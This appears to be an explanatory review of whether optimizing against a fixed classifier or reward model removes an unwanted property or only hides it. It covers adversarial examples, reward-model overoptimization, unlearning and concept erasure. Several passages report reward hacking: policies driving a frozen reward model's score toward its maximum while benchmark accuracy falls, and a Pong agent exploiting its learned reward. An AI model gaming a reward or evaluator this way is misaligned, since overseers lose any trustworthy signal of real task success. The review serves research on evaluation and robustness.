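# Does Optimizing Against a Frozen Judge Remove a Concept or Only Hide It?

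## What it means to remove a property rather than hide it

Machine-learning developers often try to reduce an unwanted property, such as toxicity in text or nudity in images, by optimizing against a classifier that scores it. They change the output, or the model that produces it, until the score falls. For example, a program might rewrite an insulting comment by swapping words and scoring each new version with a fixed toxicity classifier, stopping once the score drops below a threshold. The result may be a polite comment, or it may be the same insult in wording so unusual that the classifier gives it a low score. Both would pass, so the score alone doesn't show whether the program removed the insult or hid it.

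The same procedure can remove a property from some outputs and hide it in others. *ToxiGen* (2022), which built a dataset of machine-written text for hate-speech detection, gave a language model toxic prompts and steered its choice of each next word using both the model's probability for that word and a fixed toxicity classifier's probability that the sentence so far was benign. Some of the resulting sentences were still toxic although the classifier scored them as benign, and the researchers wanted these as hard test cases. In other sentences, the steering removed the toxicity.

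The evaluator whose score is under optimization is the *judge*, and a *frozen judge* keeps the same parameters throughout. *Removal* means that the property is absent by tests that played no part in the optimization. *Hiding* means that the judge's score no longer registers the property but another test still finds it. (Researchers who erase properties from models usually call them concepts.)

### Two ways for a score to fall

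For an output x, write the judge's score as

s(x) = p(x) + e(x),

where p is the true amount of the property and e is the judge's error. A rewrite changes the score by the change in p plus the change in e. Suppose a comment scores 0.9 and its true toxicity is also 0.9. A polite rewrite brings p down to 0.1 and leaves e at zero. A disguised insult leaves p at 0.9 and takes e to −0.8. The score is 0.1 either way, and nothing in s steers the optimizer toward the first route. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same split for any measure and the goal behind it, under the name of discrepancy for the error.

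The same split applies when the aim is to raise a score. A reward model learns to score outputs from people's preferences between pairs of answers. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this example. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, whose remark on monetary economics Keith Hoskin later reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularized.

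Goodhart's law has exceptions, which depend largely on how the error is distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two cases. In the first, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the score then keeps raising the goal by a fixed share of each gain, even though the correlation between score and goal fades to zero. In the second, extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. The goal then falls to its minimum as the score rises without limit. A developer usually can't check which case applies because, in practice, neither the goal nor the error can be measured directly.

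### Forms of pressure, and why freezing matters

Several optimization methods can find a judge's errors. Gradient steps on an input adjust each pixel or coordinate according to how the score responds to it. Gradient steps on a model's weights can shift everything the model produces. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the model being trained, called the policy, and uses the judge's score as a reward to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Selection draws several samples and keeps the one with the best score, without changing any weights.

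When the judge is frozen, e is a fixed function. A phrase with an undeserved low score keeps that score throughout training, so a long enough search can find it, and the reward for using it never goes away. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, where they trained game-playing agents using rewards from a predictor fitted to comparisons of short clips of play. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the real reward. At Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to extremely long volleys. Gathering comparisons throughout training prevented such exploits.

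A co-trained judge keeps training alongside the model, so its errors keep changing. The standard example is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to imitate real data while a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the two settle where the generated data match the real data and the discriminator outputs one half. The classical guarantees of reaching that point don't hold for actual neural networks.

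Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and updated judges in *Cooper*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using a reward model that was right about 89% of the time on a benchmark of answers. With the reward model frozen, the reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ended at 38.91%, down from 54.93% before training. When they kept updating the reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.02%. The reward model's benchmark accuracy barely changed during those updates. So a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers seems to be a poor predictor of how well it withstands optimization.

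The updates needed an outside source of correct examples. Hong and colleagues used a rule-based verifier, and 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. Training on that verifier alone already gave 57.48%. Where no such verifier exists, someone has to keep labelling outputs, and even that reduces the problem without eliminating it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained their judge on new outputs over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization (a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the larger model's) remained at the end.

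### Five tests, roughly from weak to strong

A low final score from the judge shows that the optimization worked, but not which part of the sum changed, because the optimizer acted on the sum as a whole.

A **checker** is an evaluator that developers use only to test the result. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a common metric for detoxified text, the share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic. That number counts as a check only if the classifier was not used in the rewriting. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a language model's outputs with one toxicity classifier and scored the result with another, the commercial Perspective API. On toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.87 to 0.31. This improvement on a classifier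 that was not used for filtering is some evidence of removal, though the two classifiers may share mistakes.

In a **refit test**, the tester trains a new classifier on the optimized outputs or representations, with true labels, and measures how well it predicts the property. The new classifier can learn unfamiliar wording that the old checker may miss. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers to discard demographic information about authors, with a co-trained adversary as the judge. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a classifier they trained afterwards on the same representations still did substantially better. If the new classifier can't predict the property, the result covers only that type of classifier and that amount of data. In the comment example, the labels have to describe the rewritten comments,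 because labels from the originals would let a classifier pick out formerly toxic comments by topic, even if the rewrites were polite.

**Behaviour or human inspection.** People read the outputs or test the model in use. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample. The ratings confirmed that the interventions reduced toxicity. After the strongest interventions, however, the raters found most of the continuations with high Perspective API scores harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned an identity term such as "gay". Past that point, a lower score might reflect only a change in e. Human ratings are noisy too, and agreement between the raters was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

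Inspection also covers only a model's outputs, and only for the inputs that somebody tried. *Unlearning* methods try to make a trained model forget chosen facts or skills. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods can suppress the decoder's output while the model's hidden states retain the knowledge. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested an erasure method for image generators that cut the appearance of a target concept to 4.4% of images on plain prompts. When they searched for an input that would bring the concept back, it appeared in 71.2%.

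**Recovery after brief retraining.** This test applies only to models, since a rewritten comment has nothing to retrain. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took facts that a language model had supposedly unlearned and split them at random into two sets. They retrained the model on the first set and tested it on the second. They chose facts that would not help in guessing one another, so a correct answer on the second set suggests that the knowledge was already in the weights. On facts from the model's original training, for every unlearning method they tested, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

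The test needs a baseline, a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays for this. A model that had never seen them got at most 31.2% after retraining on the other birthdays, so the procedure wasn't simply teaching the answers. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material consistently moved the weights along the same line as the erasure had, which fits a reversal of the erasure better than random drift.

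Recovering the facts is strong evidence that they were hidden, but Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover them is weaker evidence that they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the rest hidden.

### Four outcomes

All five tests check for the original property. They can distinguish removal from hiding, but they can't detect whether another fault has replaced the property or whether something useful was removed along with it.

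When Welbl and colleagues filtered a model's training data for toxicity, they reduced toxicity but also put a gender bias in its place and made the model worse at predicting text. A toxicity score would have measured only the first effect. Human raters confirmed the reduction, and on prompts in African-American English their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 against 3.412, where lower is better), but after filtering it did worse on text about the women than on text about the men. With the strictest filter, a model of 1.4 billion parameters predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered one of 417 million, and the loss grew most on text about marginalized groups and in their dialects.

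### Removed according to which tests?

A claim of removal is always relative to a set of tests. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this a precise form. Let V be the family of predictors that an observer can use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average prediction loss that any member of V achieves without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest with it. Their illustration is an encrypted message. It contains everything about the sender's plans, and almost none of that is usable to someone who can't break the cipher. Decryption adds usable information without adding any new facts. A property can sit in a model's activations in much the same way, unreadable to one family of classifiers and plain to another.

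Erasure researchers often aim only to defeat linear classifiers. A representation is *linearly guarded* when no linear predictor beats the best constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), this happens exactly when every class has the same average representation. Nonlinear classifiers may still succeed. For example, a representation might be a single number that is −1 or 1, equally often, for toxic comments and always 0 for polite ones. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, but squaring the number separates the two groups perfectly.

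The exception is a result that contains no information about the property. If X is statistically independent of Y, the usable information is zero for every family V, and no further computation on X can recover any. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) bases its definition of perfect erasure on this condition. Deeb and Roger apply it to weights. If unlearning truly removes the year the World Health Organization was founded, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those it would have produced had the year been 1949 instead of 1948.

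Independence is hard to confirm because mutual information, the standard measure of it, is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Getting close to independence can also make a representation less useful. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much usefulness is lost as protection against nonlinear classifiers increases. The loss was smaller in more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes better separated before erasure.

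## Adversarial examples: changing an image classifier's verdict

Image classifiers are the simplest case of optimization against a frozen judge, because anyone can look at the picture afterwards. To make an *adversarial example*, someone takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, say of a dog, and adjusts its pixels until the label changes. If the classifier had ordinary training, the changes needed are often too small for people to notice. The property in question is the dog, which people can still see, so this is the clearest case of hiding.

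### How tiny changes add up

Developers train a classifier by computing how its loss, a measure of its mistakes, responds to a small change in each weight. The same calculation works with the weights frozen and the pixels free to move. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a classifier with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for every pixel, the direction that makes the classifier do worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step formula:

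x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it takes the roughly 150,000 values in a small colour photograph, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog". One photograph scores +5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%. An attacker then shifts every value by 0.007, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.00007, but all 150,000 together lower it by 10.5. The score drops to −5.5, and the probability of "dog" falls below 1%. If the direction of each shift were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

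In general, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. Each pixel value changes by only ε however large n is, so the optimizer can move the score further on a bigger image.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough around a given image for small changes to add up in the same way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images and found more non-linearity in the direction of the one-step formula than in random directions. The linear sum explains how small changes can have a large effect, but it is only part of what happens in real networks.

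### The first experiments

The discovery came before the formula. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They minimized

c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they kept every pixel within its normal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, with every network. In one demonstration they took randomly chosen photographs and made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065.

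On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0% and left the digits readable. So a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller change optimized against it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step formula to make an MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so the judge's confidence did not indicate that it was wrong.

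They then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits with their true labels, making new alterations as the network changed. This method, called *adversarial training*, reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Testing the new network on digits altered against the original one was close to a refit test, and the error rate was only 19.6%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

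### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Why would a classifier respond to changes that mean nothing to people? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes do mean something. For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

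E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it.

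To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that class, and labeled the photograph with it. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

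Some of that accuracy could have come from traces of visible features, so a second version of the experiment gave every dog the same wrong label. Anything the classifier learned about the visible dog would then lower its test score. It still scored 43.7%, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that go with the new label in ordinary photographs.

This means that whether the alteration hides the property or changes it depends on how "dog" is defined. The alteration hides the dog if the word means the animal that people see, but changes part of the property if it means whatever predicts the label in the dataset. This also suggests why a checker trained on ordinary photographs may share the judge's mistake while a refit test can avoid it, since the invisible patterns no longer predict the label in altered photographs with true labels.

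Researchers still dispute how much the account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. A second classifier should catch such a bug more easily than a pattern that both classifiers learned from the data.

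### When the judge resists small changes

Later forms of adversarial training search harder for the worst change at each step. They choose weights θ to minimize

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)],

the average loss L after the most damaging change δ of size at most ε. Classifiers trained this way are called *robust*, and optimizing against them gives a very different result.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, ran the same gradient procedure on ordinary and robust classifiers, allowing much larger changes to the images than those used to train the robust classifiers. The limit on CIFAR-10 was a distance of 4.7, compared with 0.314 in training. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it was 40, compared with 1. Images optimized against an ordinary classifier looked like noisy copies of the original, while those optimized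 against a robust one often looked like members of the new class. The limit was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

In the same work, Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a simple model in which each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely related to the label. Averaged together, the weak features predict the label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker can reverse every weak feature with a tiny shift, while reversing the strong one takes a large shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this model with 99% accuracy on normal inputs gets at most 19% right under attack. Robust training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and gets 95% right with or without an attack. An attacker can change this classifier's verdict only by changing the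 strong feature.

In s = p + e, adversarial training limits how far a small change to the image can move the error e. Small changes then have little effect on the score, and larger gains come from changing features that people also use, which changes p. The judge's robustness therefore determines the outcome, even though the optimizer and its objective stay the same.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, carried this optimization far enough to generate images. They changed random blurs to raise a robust classifier's score for one class until a recognizable object appeared. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. The classifier used for the ImageNet pictures produced useful gradients even though it was only 45% accurate.

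A robust classifier can still use the wrong visible feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to separate horses from zebras, but the task was so simple that some could rely on the background instead of the animal. Optimizing against such a classifier fails to produce a meaningful translation. More robustness isn't always better either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with an independent estimate of how to make an image more realistic. The match was best at intermediate robustness and got worse at higher levels.

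Robust classifiers also remain far from reliable, even against small changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 of them, published up to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier got 93.6% of normal images right, and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on normal images. The 30 robust ImageNet classifiers averaged 73.12% on normal images and 46.69% under attacks limited to changes of 4 on the same scale. On average, they were 8.5 points less accurate on normal images than ordinary classifiers of the same design.

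An optimizer can also make changes larger than small pixel edits. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, note that small changes increasingly fail as defences improve. They used an image generator to search for new pictures of a particular corgi, in other poses and settings, that a classifier would put in a chosen wrong class. They reached that class more often than when they searched around a single photograph, and the dog stayed recognizable. Adversarial training covers only the kinds of change its designers include, and they don't usually include new backgrounds.

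### How often a second classifier makes the same mistake

If a second classifier gives an altered image its original label, that is good evidence that the label changed because of an error in the first classifier. The result is harder to interpret when both classifiers give the new label, because adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an image altered to fool one classifier also fools another that was not used in the search.

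Szegedy and colleagues separated the effects of training data and network design. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other. The table shows how often digits altered to mislead one network misled another, after the researchers enlarged the alterations to a standard size of 0.1. Each row gives the results for both directions.

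| Difference between the two networks | Error rate of the second network |
|---|---|
| Layer sizes only | 96% and 98% |
| Training images only | 27% and 43% |
| Both | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size, for comparison | about 3% |

Sharing training images affected transfer most, but even without shared images, transfer was far more common than errors from noise. Before the alterations were enlarged, they were just big enough to cause errors in the classifier they targeted, and transfer rates ranged from 5% to 26%.

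Those networks differed only in size, but modern classifiers can differ much more. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to mislead ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. After ten gradient steps, 99.6% of the altered photographs misled ResNet-50. The same images misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, only 7.5% of the time.

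A single gradient step misled ResNet-50 much less often, on 49.2% of the images, but misled VGG-16 more often, on 54.6%. The extra steps seem to have exploited errors specific to ResNet-50. Harder optimization against the judge may therefore produce mistakes that a second classifier, used as a checker, doesn't share. But some attacks are designed to transfer to other classifiers, and one of them misled VGG-16 on 84.6% of the images and the vision transformer on 46.3%.

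The transfer rate rises again when the networks have similar designs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained several copies of one network design on CIFAR-10 and found that pixel changes made against some copies worked about as well, or slightly less well, on others. Changes to the networks' internal activations mostly didn't transfer, probably because each copy had learned its own internal code. Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial examples transfer partly because networks learn the same patterns. They trained five network designs on their deliberately mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from the invisible patterns were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

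Combining several classifiers gives little protection against adversarial examples if they were all trained the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds, then combined their outputs. The combined classifier misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of the networks, and only slightly more, 91.1%, when the digits were altered to fool all twelve.

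Images altered to fool one robust classifier can also fool another. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared robust and ordinary versions of 36 network designs. Images were altered against four smaller designs and then shown to eight larger ones. Ordinary classifiers got 32.88% right when the images had been altered against other ordinary classifiers. Robust classifiers got only 13.16% right when the images had been altered against other robust ones. Images altered against ordinary classifiers did the least damage to robust ones, which still got 48.09% right. The robust classifiers in the study scored only about 50% to 72% even on unaltered images.

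Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the classifiers use. Their robust network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Robust classifiers share these visible features, so a change that disrupts them for one classifier tends to disrupt them for all. Agreement between robust classifiers could therefore mean that the picture has really changed, or only that they are all sensitive to the same modest disturbance. The second explanation is more likely in this experiment because the limit was 16 steps out of 255, about a quarter of what Tsipras and colleagues allowed under the same measure when they visibly turned ImageNet photographs into another class.

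Misleading one classifier can also affect a classifier for a different property. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) altered photographs of faces to mislead a gender classifier. The accuracy of a separate classifier that detects glasses fell from 98.69% to 88.42%, although the alterations were not meant to affect it. The researchers could reduce such side effects by adding the second classifier's accuracy to the objective, but that classifier could then no longer serve as a checker.

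Santurkar and colleagues' pictures show how transfer can distort a published quality score. The Inception Score rates generated images by how confidently and variedly a separate classifier labels them. On ImageNet their pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. The researchers explain the discrepancy by saying that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. They had raised one classifier's confidence directly, and some of that confidence probably carried over to the classifier behind the Inception Score.

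## Removing gender and other attributes from text representations

A *text representation* is the list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a word or passage so that other programs can work with its meaning. Nobody can tell by looking at the list whether a concept has been removed, as they could with a dog in a photograph. Words with similar uses get similar lists, but the lists also hold information that a developer may not want used. For example, a classifier that sorts job applications could favour men because the representations reveal gender, even if nobody entered the applicants' gender.

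Attribute removal changes the representation, or the encoder that computes it, so that classifiers can no longer predict the attribute, while keeping the rest of the information. People can't read the attribute from the numbers in a representation, so the evidence that it was removed comes almost entirely from classifiers.

### Projecting out a direction

Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction that roughly tracks gender. The score w · (he − she) measures how male or female the usage of a word w is. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines a well-known method that builds a direction from ten such pairs and removes it from every word without a gender in its definition ("nurse", but not "mother"). The direction never changes, so it is a frozen judge, and after the edit those words score zero on it.

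Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original score and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. Removing one direction out of hundreds barely changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

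They also trained a new classifier on 1,000 edited words. It predicted the original gender association of 4,000 other edited words with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before the edit. For a second method, which trains new vectors and tries to confine gender to one coordinate that users can drop, the accuracy was 96.53%.

One objection is that the new classifier may partly have recognized topics, because the labels came from the words' original scores. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones included "breastfeeding". Gonen and Goldberg reply that such associations are the real danger, because a résumé classifier can use them to favour men even when "he" and "she" are absent. As with the dog, whether the edit removed the concept depends on how the concept is defined. The edit removed gender if gender means closeness to a few gendered words, but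 mostly hid it if gender includes these wider associations.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) learned the directions from data instead. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats. Each classifier is a judge that stays frozen while the method removes its direction. Removing ten learned directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones left it at 80.7%.

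After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. A tester who used only that nonlinear classifier would have wrongly concluded that gender had been removed.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

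Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. One classifier uses the representation for the main task while a second, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute. With L for each classifier's loss, the adversary minimizes L_adversary, while the encoder and the task classifier minimize

L_task − λ L_adversary,

where λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. In practice, a *gradient-reversal layer* sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ, so the same step that improves the adversary pushes the encoder to defeat it. The judge is therefore co-trained.

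Elazar and Goldberg applied adversarial training to tweets. The main task was to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and the attribute to remove was race, with dialect as a proxy. Guessing would be right half the time for both. Without an adversary, a new classifier recovered race from the representations with 64.5% accuracy. With an adversary, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, accuracy on race fell from 71.5% to only 63.1%.

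So the training removed some of the information and hid some of the rest. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn the main task. New classifiers also recovered race from the training tweets, so the encoder hadn't simply memorized how to remove race from them. Rare words may partly explain why race was still recoverable, since the tweets that most consistently revealed it contained less frequent words. The vectors for those words may have received too few updates to lose their association with one group.

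In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found a much larger failure with the language model BERT. They trained it to predict professions from short biographies while preventing adversaries from detecting gender in its representations. The adversaries ended close to chance, but new classifiers identified gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 53.52% for always guessing the more common gender. This is probably because the encoder is trained only against an adversary's current weights. It can keep changing how it encodes gender before the adversary adapts, whereas a classifier trained afterwards learns from representations that no longer change.

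### Erasing what linear classifiers can use

The same 2022 work replaced the neural adversary with a linear one and allowed the encoder's side only a projection. The resulting game is

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(yₙ, g(θᵀPxₙ)).

Here xₙ is a representation, yₙ its attribute, θ the adversary's weights, and P a projection that removes k directions. The function g turns the linear score into a prediction. For linear regression the game has an exact solution. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues relaxed the constraint on P and alternated gradient steps on P and θ. They called this method R-LACE. The judge is again co-trained. On word vectors, removing a single direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender close to 50%, which iterative projection hadn't achieved with 20 directions. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time.

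Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, eliminated the adversary. Their formula needs only averages and covariances from labelled data, and it protects against all linear predictors at once. After erasure, the representation is linearly guarded: no predictor of the form b + Ax has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. (Convex losses include the standard ones for training linear classifiers.)

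A short proof shows that equal class averages are enough for linear guardedness. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average representation. If all classes have the same average representation, making that same prediction for everyone therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

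Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that changes the representations least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

A nonlinear rule can still identify gender perfectly after LEACE, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose each biography has a representation (a, b), with equal numbers of women and men. Women's biographies are split equally between (1, 2) and (1, −2), and men's between (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the sign of a reveals gender. The averages are (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, and a and b are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets a to 0 and leaves b unchanged. Both averages are now (0, 0). Any linear score c + wb averages c for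 both groups, so training can do no better than w = 0, which ignores the representation. But b² is 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, so the nonlinear rule b² > 2.5 identifies everyone's gender correctly.

The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. In the example, the straight cut b > 1.5, chosen by hand, would label all the men and half the women correctly, 75% overall, though ordinary training wouldn't find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear refit test on that same data is therefore certain to come out at chance, so it provides no evidence about new data.

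After Belrose and colleagues edited BERT's representations of the biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the profession classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted this classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, even though linear classifiers still could not predict gender across the dataset as a whole.

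### Damage to correlated features

All the methods so far that train a classifier assume that it relies only on the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this assumption fails even under ideal conditions. Suppose that some coordinates of the representation hold only gender, others hold only profession, and the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly. Many classifiers learn the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. If profession also helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that the classifier will therefore use profession too, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

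Removing that classifier's direction then damages the profession feature. For example, if each person is represented as (profession, gender), the correct direction to remove is (0, 1). If the classifier has learned (0.6, 0.8) instead, removing that direction moves two people with the same profession from (1, 2) and (1, −2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the sign of the profession coordinate put them in the same profession before the removal, but now puts them in different ones because of their gender. Further projections can't undo this mixing, and enough of them can shrink the representation to zero.

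Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues show that an encoder that keeps the attribute can limit the adversary to the same accuracy as one that has removed it. If the first encoder also gives the main task a wider margin, training can produce that encoder instead.

The experiments started with "clean" classifiers, which were trained so that they couldn't benefit from the unwanted attribute. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words. Iterative projection reduced accuracy on this task to chance whenever the attribute and the task were correlated. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early could be worse. In an artificial task where the attribute was sentence length, stopping when accuracy first dropped left a classifier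 whose predicted probabilities shifted by about 25% when the length changed. Adversarial training also made a clean classifier start to use the attribute.

Accuracy collapsed partly because Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen during the projections. The procedure in *Null It Out* retrains the classifier's last layer. When Ravfogel and colleagues used that procedure with 300 gender classifiers, BERT's accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, a noticeable but much smaller drop.

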